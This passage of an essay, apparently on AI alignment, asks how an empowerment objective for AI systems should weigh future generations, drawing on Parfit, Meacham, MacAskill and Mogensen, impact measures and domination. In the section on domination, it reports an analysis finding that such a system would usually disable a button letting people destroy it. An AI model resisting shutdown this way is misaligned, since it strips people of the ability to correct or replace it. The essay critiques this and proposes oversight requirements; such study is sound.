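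Parfit's dual principle settles only some of these conflicts. It ranks N people at level 100 above twice as many at level 50, because the totals are equal and each person in the smaller group has more. He finds it harder to choose between N people at 100 and twice as many at 75. When the difference is extreme, he gives priority to how much each person benefits. He considers a million people at level 1,000 better than a hundred billion at level 1, even though the larger population has a hundred times the total.

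Parfit gives no formula for combining the total benefit with the benefit per person, so a designer has to choose one. A simple candidate is to multiply the two. This gives Parfit's verdict on the million people at level 1,000, but more than a trillion people at level 1 would outrank them. Multiplying therefore only raises the number of people needed for the repugnant conclusion. Parfit admits that valuing greater totals may also lead to that conclusion by more complicated arguments. To block it, he appeals to the belief that no increase in the sum of benefits can outweigh a great loss in the quality of life if the benefits go to people whose lives are much worse.

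| No-benefit level | Save: total × benefit to each | Grow: total × benefit to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 16 × 4 = 64 | 36 × 3 = 108 |
| 2 bits | 8 × 2 = 16 | 12 × 1 = 12 |

With this formula, Save scores higher than Grow when the no-benefit level is above about 1.6 bits, compared with 2.5 bits for the collective version. This is an advantage because a designer can now prefer Save without claiming that existence harms people who have four outcomes to choose from.

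But the formula penalizes some additions that benefit the new person and make no one else worse off. With a level of 0 bits, adding a fifth later person with 1 bit to Save lowers the product from 64 to 57.8. The system must also know how many people there will be before it can score any of them. Comparing Save with End would require another rule for weighing the later generation against the people alive now.

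### Worse for whoever will be the later generation

Other philosophers want to say that Spend is worse for later people without claiming that existence is a benefit. Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, examines two such proposals, by Caspar Hare and Ralf Bader. In Hare's example, Mary can conceive a child now, while she is recovering from a disease, or wait and conceive a different, healthier child. Hare says that not waiting is worse *de dicto* for her child, meaning worse for whoever turns out to be her child, though not worse *de re*, meaning worse for that particular child. He says Mary should want to avoid what is worse *de dicto*. Parfit had noticed the same two meanings of "her child", but he treated the *de dicto* meaning as a source of confusion, while Hare thinks it describes something that matters morally.

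In this sense, Spend is worse than Save for the later generation, whoever its members will be, by 2 bits per person. The comparison is natural and doesn't require a no-benefit level, but it becomes unclear when the generation's size differs between options. Compared with Save, Grow is worse for each member of the later generation but better for the generation as a whole, so the designer has to choose between individual and collective benefits. Under End, there is no later generation to compare.

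Bader compares lives without regard to whose they are, by pairing each person in one outcome with exactly one person in the other. This works for comparing Spend with Save but not Save with Grow, because eight of Grow's later people are left unpaired.

Harney objects that proposals of this kind ignore the welfare of future people who have no counterpart, and that they don't distinguish harming a particular person from merely causing someone worse off to exist in another's place. He also argues that they are only "pseudo person-affecting". This last objection seems right, since someone who has 2 bits has not lost anything just because another person would have had 4. But it matters less to a designer who wants a good ranking and doesn't need it to count as person-affecting. The missing distinction won't trouble anyone who accepts Parfit's No-Difference View.

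### Matching people across options

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, gives the most detailed rule for comparisons of this kind, and it covers populations of different sizes. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of options, match people one to one. Anyone who already exists at the time of the choice matches themselves.
2. Match as many of the others as possible.
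3. If several ways of matching remain, use one that gives the option under assessment the least harm.
4. Find each person's peak, the highest level that they or their matches have under any option. Non-existence counts as 0.
5. Add up how far the people who exist under an option fall below their peaks. This sum is the option's harm, and only options with the least harm are permissible.

Under Spend, each of the four later people has 2 bits less than their match under Save, for a total of 8 bits of harm. Under Save, each of the four people alive now has 1 bit less than under Spend, for a total of 4 bits of harm. Under Grow, present people again lose 4 bits between them. Four of the twelve later people also have 1 bit less than their matches under Save, while the other eight have no match there, so their peak is their own 3 bits and they add no harm. The total harm under Grow is therefore 8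 bits.

| Available options | Spend | Save | Grow | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend and Save | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| Spend, Save and Grow | 8 | 4 | 8 | – |
| All four | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The figures leave out discounting. Save wins the first two comparisons, and the extra people under Grow don't help Grow. In a choice between two options, the rule also avoids the repugnant conclusion. Suppose we can create a million people with 10 bits each or a much larger population with 0.1 bits each. A million people in the larger population are each matched with someone in the smaller one who is 9.9 bits better off, so choosing the larger population does 9.9 million bits of harm, however many others it contains. But Hinz and Rückert argue, in an unpublished manuscript cited by Harney, that the repugnant conclusion returns when there are three options.

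End comes out best once it is available, as it did when we minimized the losses that Roberts's view counts. Meacham grants in an online comment that a choice between two populated futures and an empty one can lead to the same result. But he points out that matching doesn't cause this, since the rule would also favour the empty future if the same individuals existed in both populated futures.

Meacham defends the verdict on a case of this type. Each populated future would be permissible if the empty one were the only alternative, but he argues that an option can be permissible in each pair and still be wrong when all three are available. He sees this dependence on the alternatives as a strength because, without it, no theory can keep our intuitive judgements in some well-known puzzles about adding people. The position is consistent, but a designer who adopts the rule for a system that can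 choose End will need another rule to stop the system from choosing it.

In Meacham's theory, a life below zero counts as harm even if the person has no match. Power is never below zero, so a system could add any number of people with 0 bits of power without doing any harm, provided that everyone else keeps their matches. The designer could prevent this by scoring non-existence above zero, but then the rule would need a no-benefit level after all. If that level were 2 bits, each unmatched person with 0.1 bits would add 1.9 bits of harm.

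### Is the matching arbitrary?

No fact about the world seems to connect a particular person under Spend with a particular person under Save. When both options have the same number of people, this doesn't affect the result, because the difference in harm between the options equals the difference between their total bits no matter how we pair people.

With different numbers, the pairing can decide the outcome. Suppose Grow instead gives four of its later people 4 bits each and the other eight 2 bits each. If Save's later people are matched with the four who get 4 bits, Grow does them no harm, and the two options tie. If they are matched with four of the eight who get 2 bits, Grow does 8 bits of harm, and Save wins. Meacham's third step selects the first pairing, so it favours the larger population, although its main purpose is to stop any remaining freedom in the matching from changing the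 verdict.

Meacham bases the matching on David Lewis's counterpart theory. In this theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" means that someone sufficiently like Bob is a plumber in another possible world. Which similarities matter depends on the context. Meacham points out that we readily say waiting would be better for the 14-year-old girl's child, which suggests that we already match the two possible children when we make moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such proposals as attempts to show that the non-identity problem rests on mistaken assumptions about what makes a person worse off.

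He also asks us to judge the matching and the harm rule as a pair, partly by whether their verdicts are plausible. Relying on the verdicts weakens his defence, because many people will find the one about End hard to accept. Those who reject counterpart theory can still use the procedure, but he concedes that it is then less well motivated.

Williams looks for a way to match people that doesn't depend on the verdicts, and proposes three kinds of objective similarity, which he calls biological, environmental and decisional. This seems promising for Mary's choice, because her two possible children would have the same mother and probably much the same home. It is harder to apply to people born after two centuries of different policies, who may share no ancestors or institutions with anyone under the other plan.

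The system that kept a score for "person 417" also matched people, but by their places in its model of the population. A designer who uses such a model should state how the model assigns people to places and how it treats places that are empty under one of the plans.

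## Writing the duty as a constraint: baselines, minimum levels and domination

A system that maximizes a term has reason to cause or prevent births whenever this raises its score. A constraint instead rules out some options and leaves the choice among the rest to another goal, such as helping the user. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could assist its current principal (the person or organization it works for) as long as it keeps aggregate human power from declining in the long run. Once a system satisfies such a constraint, it has nothing to gain from adding or removing people. But the designer still has to set the minimum acceptable level of power and decide whose power the constraint protects.

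### Nobody may have less power than under the baseline

The obvious rule is to leave nobody with less power than they would have under a baseline, which is often what would happen if the AI did nothing. How this rule affects later generations depends on how it treats people who exist under only one of the baseline and the AI's plan. On a narrow reading, the rule protects only people who exist under both. On a broader reading, anyone who exists under the baseline but not under the plan has lost all their power. The table shows which of the four options each reading permits, taking each option in turn as the baseline.

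| Baseline | Only people in both outcomes count | Missing people count as losers |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | Spend, End | Spend |
| Save | all four | Save |
| Grow | all four | Grow |
| End | Spend, End | Spend, End |

On the narrow reading, Spend passes under every baseline because the rule, like the narrow term, does not count Spend's later people. If Spend is what would happen by default, the rule forbids Save, because Save would leave each person alive now with 3 bits instead of 4. A narrow term could let gains to other people outweigh this loss, but a strict constraint would not.

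If missing people count as losers, the system usually has to follow the baseline. For example, if it suggests a later train and a couple conceives a different child as a result, the child they would otherwise have had counts as having lost everything.

The baseline can also be a person's own past. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends a partly temporal account of harm, which compares how someone fares with how they fared earlier. On such an account, a later person who has 5 bits at age twenty and 2 bits at forty has suffered a loss, regardless of who else might have existed. This protects people who live through the decay of their institutions, but not a generation that has 2 bits from the start.

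### The paralysis argument

In the table, each option affects people only in the ways listed. Real actions have many side effects, which make even the narrow rule hard to satisfy. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that ordinary moral constraints on doing harm, combined with the long-run effects of ordinary actions, imply that we should do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the constraints.

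The argument starts from the same facts about conception as the non-identity problem. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably changed who is conceived once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives, even slightly. A single drive may not affect that many, but an AI system with a million daily users could in one day.

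The people who exist as a result then affect others. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in a thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be involved in a fatal accident. So some people will die because of a driver who would not otherwise have existed, while others will live because a different driver was never born. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger.

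This uncertainty matters because most people who believe in constraints don't think harms and benefits cancel out. They think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than both the reasons against allowing it and the reasons to provide benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar for shaking the box. On standard views you should not shake the box, and they think driving to the supermarket is much the same.

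They also reject restoring the balance by giving extra weight to benefits we bring about ourselves. Suppose there is one vial of a drug, and you could use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the five be saved, so it can't matter very much whether you bring about a benefit yourself.

The same reasoning applies to power. Suppose a loss of one bit counts double if the system causes it and once if the system allows it, while gains count once either way. An action will lead to 3,000 gains and 1,000 losses of one bit each, and as far as anyone can tell, doing nothing will too. Acting scores 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000, and doing nothing scores 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000. Acting would still score lower if it also directly gave the user a few hundred bits.

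*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paralysis argument needs a very strong asymmetry between harm and benefit. Having a child also leads to many unpredictable harms and benefits, yet few people who accept constraints on harm conclude that nobody may have children. The post concludes that the asymmetry is probably too weak to produce paralysis, since the benefits of an ordinary life may far outweigh the harms. In the example, acting scores above zero, but doing nothing scores higher because it allows just as many benefits. The objection therefore doesn't answer the comparative form of the argument.

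### Replies based on who loses and how

The non-identity problem would limit the argument if an action could harm only people who would have existed anyway. Such people become rare over time, so the argument would not cover most of the distant future. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many believers in constraints reject this account of harm. They also expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an ordinary action owes their existence to it. Adams and Parfit estimated shorter times, but for policies for whole communities.

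A strict narrow rule is therefore too restrictive for early generations and too permissive for later ones. Many people in the first few generations will exist whatever the system does, and almost every large action will leave some of them with less power than they would have had, so the rule forbids nearly everything. In later generations, the rule forbids almost nothing because hardly anyone exists under both plans.

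A designer could instead require that no action lower anyone's expected power, judged when the system acts. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) defends a similar reply to the paralysis argument. On this view, if behavior does not increase anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Suggesting a later train does not raise anyone's risk in any way we could know about, so the system may suggest it.

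MacAskill and Mogensen test this kind of reply with a case about an AI system. A town considers buying an ambulance whose software will disable the brakes if running over a pedestrian is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the purchase improves everyone's chances. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town may not use the ambulance, even if it chose the ambulance for other reasons and all cars drive themselves by law. Anyone who shares this intuition has a reason to want more than a rule about expected power, though people who think improving everyone's chances is enough will not share it.

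The rule also gives odd results for later generations. By the calculation used for Roberts's argument, Spend halves each possible later person's expected power compared with Save, so the rule forbids Spend if Save is the baseline. But the rule also forbids any plan that slightly lowers the number of births, since this lowers every possible person's chance of existing. A commenter on the forum post worries that if such a rule allows small risks spread over many people but not harm to a known victim, an agent has a reason to avoid finding out who the victims will be. This would be a bad incentive for an AI system that can choose what to investigate.

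Another approach is to forbid only intended losses. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting that the doctrine of double effect could block the paralysis argument. According to this doctrine, a harm that we intend, or use as a means, is harder to justify than one that we merely foresee. One reason the post gives for doubting this reply is that most believers in constraints also want to forbid driving over one person on the way to saving five. In any case, limiting the constraint to intended losses would be a poor choice for later generations. Under Spend, leaving later people with only 2 bits is an unintended side effect of giving present people more.

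MacAskill and Mogensen give counterexamples to three other exemptions that would tempt a developer, which are for improbable losses, losses that come about through other people's decisions, and losses at the end of a very complicated chain of events. A fixed cut-off for small probabilities would treat a risk of killing a million people like an equal risk of killing one. It is wrong to sell weapons to a brutal dictator even though the dictator decides how to use them. And if you press a button on a box, knowing that this will kill someone, you have killed that person, however many mechanisms are inside the box.

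MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to escape the problem by acting for the sake of the very long-term future, so that the intended effects are no longer small compared with the unpredictable ones. For an empowerment objective, this would replace the constraint with something close to a goal of improving the far future, which a designer who chose a constraint was trying to avoid.

### When doing nothing is not neutral

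MacAskill and Mogensen admit that inaction isn't always a safe default, though both the baseline rule and the paralysis argument treat it as one. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie still while he suffocates, you have done more than let him die. They are therefore not fully confident that their argument leads to immobility, though they think the other conclusions it might lead to would be almost as unattractive.

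An AI system that already runs much of a country's administration is often like the person lying on top of someone else. If it stops, payments and hospital schedules may stop too. The baseline also becomes less demanding as people come to depend on the system. Suppose that under Delegation the old institutions have disappeared, and each citizen would have 0 bits without the system. A system that leaves citizens with 1 bit then satisfies the rule, because they have more than they would if it did nothing.

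A designer could set the baseline to the world in which nobody ever deployed the system. This prevents the standard from falling, but the comparison becomes more speculative each year, and after a century or two hardly anyone would exist in both worlds.

### Impact measures

AI safety researchers ran into similar difficulties with impact measures, which penalize a system for changing the world too much relative to a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such measure, relative reachability, in 2018. For each possible state of the world, the system compares how easily it can reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it under the baseline. It averages the losses in reachability across states and subtracts a multiple of that average from its reward. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

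Relative reachability depends heavily on what distinguishes one state from another. Suppose that 1,000 states are reachable under the baseline, all containing a child called Anna. After a small delay, her parents have Ben instead. The system can now reach 1,000 states that contain Ben and are otherwise the same, but none of the original 1,000. Because the measure counts lost states and does not offset them with new ones, the small delay incurs the same penalty as the destruction of every option. If the description of a state records only that the couple has one child, the delay incurs no penalty.

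Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's attainable utility preservation (2020) uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. It penalizes an action for changing how well the system could pursue each goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. Whether a change of identity matters then depends on the goals. If Ben is born instead of Anna, the goal of having Anna alive becomes unattainable. But a goal that gives every state a random score between 0 and 1 is barely affected, because the best of 1,000 states with Ben will usually score within a few thousandths of the best of 1,000 states with Anna. The method penalizes gains as well as losses, so it encourages caution but also discourages the system from improving its options.

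Later work paid more attention to what happens after the system's task. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding a system for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, with no credit for tasks that would have become impossible under the baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2022) had a system take account of other agents' future wellbeing and ability to act. Heitzig and Potham mainly object that the earlier impact measures record what the system can still reach, not what people can. Their capability C is the discounted probability that a person attains a goal. It combines elements of both measures and applies them to humans.

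In a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world coarsely, using a very large number of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices in Shanghai, and penalizing an AI system if these differ much from what they would have been had nobody switched it on. A designer concerned with later generations could choose variables such as the number of people alive and how many of them have each amount of power. Replacing Anna with Ben would then not count as an impact, because these variables, like an anonymous ranking, don't depend on who the people are.

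A description can also be too coarse. The average is 5 bits if 1,000 people have 5 bits of power each, but also if 900 have about 5.56 bits and 100 have none. A constraint on the average alone would therefore allow the system to take every choice away from a tenth of the population. To prevent this, the designer needs the full distribution of power. The system should compare predicted distributions, not exact outcomes, because even a harmless action changes many details in ways nobody can foresee.

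### Holding present aggregate power constant

Heitzig and Potham's permissibility rule has this anonymous form. It takes the present level of aggregate power as the standard and imagines that level continuing forever. An action is permissible only if expected long-term power is at least as high as it would be on that imagined path. In terms of the sums used earlier, where lower is better, the condition is:

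expected discounted sum from the next period onwards ≤ present sum ÷ (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the total if the present sum recurred in every period. In the examples, ξ and η are again 1, so a person with 3 bits contributes ⅛ to each period's sum.

In a population of eight people with 3 bits each, the sum is 8 × ⅛ = 1. If every later generation consists of eight different people with 3 bits each, the sum stays at 1 and the system meets the standard exactly. The rule doesn't depend on whether any particular person has lost anything, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise when the number of people is constant.

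If sixteen people with 3 bits each replace the original eight, the sum is 2 and the system fails, although each person has as many options as before. If the sixteen have 4 bits each, the sum is 1 again and the system passes. Each time the population doubles, everyone needs another bit for the system to keep passing. A population that shrinks to one person with no choice also has a sum of 1, so the rule treats it as no worse than the original eight. With ξ = 2, a doubling requires only half a bit more per person, but the rule still penalizes growth.

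The rule can be adapted to the four options by ending the imagined path after two generations. With γ = 0.9, the standard is 1.9 times the present sum. The result depends on how much power the four people alive now have when the system decides:

| Power of each present person beforehand | Highest permissible sum | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.475 | End |
| 3 bits | 0.95 | Save, End |
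| 2 bits | 1.9 | all four |

End always passes because an empty generation adds nothing to the sum. The repaired formula from the impersonal term fixes this too. If we set the critical level at 2 bits and require the score to be at least 1.9 times its present value, Save and Grow pass from a starting point of 3 bits, while Spend and End fail. From a starting point of 4 bits, only Grow passes, even though it leaves everyone with 3 bits instead of 4, because the extra people make up for the lost options.

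The table also shows that the standard is lax when people are already badly off. If a war reduces the original eight people from 3 bits to 1, their sum rises from 1 to 4. The system may then keep every later generation at 1 bit, even if it could easily restore the original 3. A designer who wants a recovery has to store an earlier level as the standard. Heitzig and Potham mention a related constraint, never letting long-term power fall below its starting value, but warn that it may be impossible to satisfy.

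Because the rule uses a discounted total, it can also permit a plan much like Depletion. Suppose eight people have 3 bits each, and the system can raise this to 4 bits for some generations at the cost of a permanent fall to 2 bits afterwards. With γ = 0.9 per generation, the rule permits this plan if the good period lasts at least 11 generations. If it lasts at least 26, the rule permits even a permanent fall to 0 bits. If the system applies the rule again a generation into the plan, the standard will have risen to 4 bits, so the system would have to avoid the coming fall. If the fall is unavoidable by then, no action is permissible.

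### A minimum level of power

A fixed minimum doesn't fall when present levels fall, and it needs no comparison with another outcome. A rule could require that every later person have at least 3 bits. Anyone below that minimum would then have a complaint, even if the same person could not have existed with more. This approach relies on an account of harm in which an act can harm people without making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the main strategies for solving the non-identity problem.

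*Can we harm and benefit in creating?* (Harman 2004) considers a policy that allows radioactive waste. The policy would be more convenient for us, but the pollution would make later people ill. Without the policy, different people would exist. Harman holds that we harm people by causing them to be in certain bad states, such as "pain, early death, bodily damage, and deformation", regardless of how their lives compare with never existing. The policy also gives them lives worth living, but on Harman's view this does not justify the harm if we could have provided similar benefits to others without similar harms.

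This last step applies to the choice between Spend and Save. Save also creates four people, and it gives them more power, so the benefit of existing can't justify leaving people with 2 bits. If Spend and End were the only options, that benefit might be enough to justify it. But Harman's examples are mostly bodily injuries, so a designer has to argue separately that having few options is a bad state in itself and not just less of a good thing.

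Seana Shiffrin's 1999 account comes closer to power because it connects harm with conditions that put a person's life in conflict with their will. Shiffrin holds that we may impose a harm without consent to prevent a greater harm, but not merely to provide a benefit. In her example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane onto an island whose people he has no other way to reach, and one bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander is glad to have the gold but still has a complaint, because nobody asked him. Creating someone also imposes burdens without consent, so a person with 2 bits could complain while being glad to exist. Nearly everyone else could complain too, since every life has some unwanted burdens. Shiffrin accepts that creating people is morally problematic in this way. A system that applied her idea without a minimum level would have a reason against every birth.

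The minimum level comes from Lukas Meyer's threshold view, on which an action harms someone if it causes that person to fall below a specified standard, whether or not the person could have been better off. The person can still say that they would rather exist than not. A defender of the view can reply that this doesn't remove the harm, just as someone whose arm is broken by a falling gold bar may be glad to have the gold but still has a broken arm. A critic will answer that "harm" no longer explains what is wrong, because no one has been made worse off. The view seems most convincing when falling below the minimum is serious enough that we would call it a violation in any life, whatever its cause.

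The position of the floor changes the verdict on the test case:

| Minimum for everyone | Options that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | all four |
| 3 bits | Save, Grow, End |
| 4 bits | End |

A floor of 4 bits rules out Save because present people would have only 3. If the floor applied only to later people, Save would pass as well. End passes at every level shown, because a generation with no members has nobody below the floor. Since present people have more power under End than under Save, a system whose remaining goal is to help its users would choose End. A designer who relies on a minimum therefore needs a separate rule to protect the continuation of humanity.

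Bits may also be the wrong unit for a minimum. Someone who can choose among eight colours of the same jacket might have 3 bits but be unable to leave an employer. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that their measure is distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum avoids this by assessing what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum proposes a minimum for each of ten central capabilities, including health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. But Heitzig and Potham note that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. The system would also have to understand what each item means in a society that doesn't exist yet. A sensible compromise is to define the minimum as a short list of specific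 abilities, such as leaving a job and removing a government, and to use bits only for what lies above that minimum.

The minimum should also apply to people at a suitable age. Newborns can bring about very little, and Heitzig and Potham's measure heavily discounts abilities that are decades away. A strict minimum on present power could therefore count every birth as a violation.

Any minimum that applies to each individual again paralyzes the system. In a large population, some people will fall below the minimum whatever the system does, and each large action changes which people do. If causing such a person to exist counts as harming them, nearly every action harms someone. The non-identity problem is even less of an excuse here, because the minimum applies even to people who would not otherwise have existed. The designer can avoid this paralysis by limiting how many people fall below the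 minimum, whoever they are.

But "how many" can mean a number or a share. Suppose 20 of 1,000 later people fall below the floor under one plan, and 45 of 3,000 under another. The second plan more than doubles the number but reduces the share from 2% to 1.5%. A limit on the number favours small populations. If the limit is on the share, the system can meet it by adding people who are well off. Requiring that neither rise is safer, though it will rule out some plans that most people would accept.

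Heitzig and Potham's aggregate contains a softer minimum. It strongly protects a person's last binary choice, and they defend this by appealing to minimal individual rights. The protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who also start with one bit. For it to hold against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. A designer who wants a minimum that holds however many other people would gain should write it as a constraint.

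A minimum level doesn't constrain choices that keep everyone at or above it. With a minimum of 3 bits, a system may lower a later generation's power from 10 bits to 3. Parfit's Lesser Depletion, in which later people still live much better than we do, has this structure. So a minimum helps prevent disasters but is much less useful for deciding how to share power across generations.

### Leaving later people the capacity to live as well

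The economist Robert Solow proposed a more demanding standard in a 1991 lecture. He described sustainability as an obligation to leave later people the option or capacity to be as well off as we are. This does not require us to preserve any particular resource. We may use up oil, for instance, if we leave enough technology and equipment to replace what it did for us.

Solow's emphasis on capacity fits an empowerment objective well. It translates naturally into a standard that later people should have at least as much power per person as present people. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's rule, this standard doesn't become stricter when the population grows. Sixteen people with 3 bits each meet a standard set by eight people with 3 bits each. If present people have 4 bits each when the system decides, Save meets the standard, Spend and Grow do not, and End meets it trivially.

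A person with 2 bits can sensibly complain that earlier people had 4, even if that person could not have had more, because the complaint compares them with members of another generation, not with another version of the same life. But the complaint is more about unfairness than harm, and its force depends on whether earlier people were entitled to what they had. If each generation must pass on the level it had, a generation that lives on 4 bits only because it is using up what others need may be required to do something impossible. A generation that has very little would owe its successors very little, even when it could easily give them more.

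Here too, an average across the population can be high even when a small group has no options. To rule this out, the designer could require the least powerful tenth of later people to have at least as much power as the least powerful tenth have now. This requirement combines Solow's standard with a moving minimum, and it still doesn't depend on who the later people are.

### Unchecked power over later people

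A person can have many options and still depend on someone else's goodwill for all of them. Philip Pettit calls this domination, which roughly means that someone you don't control can interfere in your choices. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases for years, but the master can change his mind at any time. On Pettit's view, the slave is unfree even if the master never does.

Measures of attainable outcomes can miss domination. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's capabilities from the system's expected behaviour, so a citizen who can choose among 32 outcomes because the system will permit all of them has 5 bits of power, the same as someone whom nobody could stop. Their stylised analysis also finds that, in most cases, their system would disable a button that lets a person destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove the power it provides. It would usually leave a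 pause button working. Later citizens could then score highly on this measure while having no way to get rid of the system.

An appendix to their paper offers a partial remedy by having the system assume that it may one day fail or become corrupt. This makes dependence on the system less attractive, but the effect can be small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system will force one outcome on the citizen and block the other 31. With their suggested exponent of 2, and ignoring delays, the citizen's power falls only from 5 bits to about 4.7. A designer who objects to domination as such needs a direct requirement, such as that people can always inspect, overrule and replace the system without its cooperation.

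This requirement deals with the non-identity problem unusually well. Harry, the child in Roberts's example whose parents agreed before his conception to sell him, may owe his existence to the contract. But once he exists, his owner could make him better off by freeing him, so he has an ordinary complaint against the owner. Similarly, people born under Delegation may owe their existence to the system's earlier choices, but if the system keeps them under unchecked control, it wrongs existing people whom it could release.

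It is less clear whether dead people can dominate the living. John Nolt argued in 2011 that today's emitters of greenhouse gases dominate later generations, because those generations cannot resist them or hold them to account. One might reply that emitters can no longer interfere or change their minds once they have died, so later people suffer from the emitters' actions without being under their control. This doubt does not apply to an AI system that is still operating, because it can still interfere, but it does apply to one that locked in rules and was then switched off.

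People can also lose power without being dominated. Under Spend, four later people might have only 2 bits each because earlier people used up their resources, though no person or machine controls them. They could replace their government whenever they liked and would still have only four outcomes each. A constraint against domination would forbid the loss of political control under Delegation but permit this version of Spend, so it must be combined with a rule about how much power later people have.

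## How much each formulation asks of present people

Any duty to later people may require a sacrifice from people alive now. In the test case, choosing Save over Spend leaves each of the four people alive now with 3 bits instead of 4, and gives each person in the next generation 4 bits instead of 2. Formulations that all rank Save above Spend can still differ in how large a loss to present people they would allow.

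This section compares the formulations by their present sacrifice, which is the largest loss per person at which Save still ranks at least as high as Spend. The four people alive now each start with 4 bits and lose the same amount. Later people still have 2 bits each under Spend and 4 under Save, and the discount factor γ is still 0.9 per generation.

### One later generation

Under the narrow term, the most that present people can be asked to sacrifice is 0 bits. If each of the four people alive now loses x bits under Save, Save scores 4x bits lower than Spend, so any loss ranks Save below Spend.

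Save gives later people 8 bits more in total than Spend, or 7.2 after discounting. If the objective adds up everyone's bits, the people alive now can lose 7.2 bits between them, or 1.8 bits each, before their losses cancel this gain.

Heitzig and Potham's formula allows slightly more when we apply it to whoever is alive at each time, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1. Spend has a discounted sum of 1.15, and lower sums are better. Each bit that people lose doubles their contribution to the sum, so the condition for Save is:

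0.25 × 2^x + 0.225 ≤ 1.15

This simplifies to 2^x ≤ 3.7, so x can be at most log₂(3.7), or about 1.89 bits.

Most of the other terms give one of these two figures. The wide collective term gives 1.8, and the repaired formula and the roster of every possible person give 1.89, because Spend and Save create equally many people. Without a discount, every ranking that ignores who people are and when they live would give exactly 2 bits, because after a loss of 2 bits, Save leaves present people with 2 bits and later people with 4, the same amounts as Spend with the generations swapped.

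The discount factor also determines whether Save is worth the original loss of one bit per present person. The formula gives Save a sum of 0.5 + 0.25γ and Spend a sum of 0.25 + γ. A smaller sum is better, so Save is better only when γ exceeds 1/3. If we add up bits instead, present people lose 4 in total and later people gain 8γ after discounting, so γ has to exceed 1/2.

These rules could take more from one person than an equal split of the loss suggests. If three of the four people alive now lose nothing, the formula lets the fourth lose about 3.56 bits, and adding up bits lets that person lose all 4. The permitted loss can also grow with the size of the later generation. Under Grow, the twelve later people have 28 bits more in total than the four under Spend, or 25.2 bits more after discounting. Present people have only 16 bits in total, so an objective that adds up bits would let them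 lose all of their power in exchange for Grow. The repaired formula with a critical level of 2 bits would limit the loss to about 2.68 bits each.

### The same gain in every later generation

A system that preserves institutions or a resource may benefit many generations. Suppose every later generation consists of four new people, who have 4 bits each under Save and 2 under Spend, and only the people alive now have fewer bits under Save.

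With ξ = 1, Save lowers each later generation's sum from 1 to 0.25, a gain of 0.75. The discount weights (0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on) add up to 9, so the total discounted gain is 9 × 0.75 = 6.75. Taking the four people alive now from 4 bits to 0 raises their sum from 0.25 to 4, a loss of 3.75. The formula therefore ranks Save higher even if it completely disempowers them. Eight generations of the gain would be enough for this result, or three if the formula added up bits instead.

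A higher ξ protects people with little power more strongly, but it only partly solves the problem:

| Rule | One later generation | Every later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow term | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Sum of bits | 1.8 | all 4 |
| Formula with ξ = 1 | 1.89 | all 4 |
| Formula with ξ = 2 | 1.93 | 3.54 |
| Formula with ξ = 3 | 1.95 | 3.05 |

With ξ = 3, people alive now keep about 0.95 bits each, slightly less than a single choice between two outcomes. The formula allows their complete disempowerment for any ξ up to 1.5. As ξ grows, the sacrifice by present people approaches 2 bits in both columns, because in the limit only the least powerful people count. Present people then keep at least the 2 bits that later people would have under Spend.

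Raising η, the parameter for inequality between periods, has the same effect here as raising ξ. Everyone within a generation has equal power, so the result depends only on the product of η and ξ. A designer who mainly wants to protect one generation from having to sacrifice for all the others would naturally use η, though a higher η also penalizes large generations more heavily.

### What Corollary 4.1 protects

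The formula allows this even though it strongly protects a person's last binary choice. Under Heitzig and Potham's Corollary 4.1, gains to k others cannot make up for one person losing that choice as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. They acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

But the corollary is about present aggregate power, P, so it covers only trade-offs within a single moment. When the people who gain live later, their gains enter through the long-term total, L, and new people keep arriving who can gain. To extend the protection across time, we have to count all of them, each weighted by the discount factor. Suppose that one person now would drop from 1 bit to 0, and that one later person in every generation would rise from 1 bit to any level. With η = 1, the formula rules this out only if:

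γ ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The left-hand side takes the place of k. It is 9 when γ is 0.9, so ξ must be at least 3.32. It is 99 when γ is 0.99, so ξ must be at least 6.64. If later generations are ten times as large as the present one, the left-hand side is ten times as large too. No fixed ξ protects a person's last bit in every case, because the number of people who might gain has no fixed limit.

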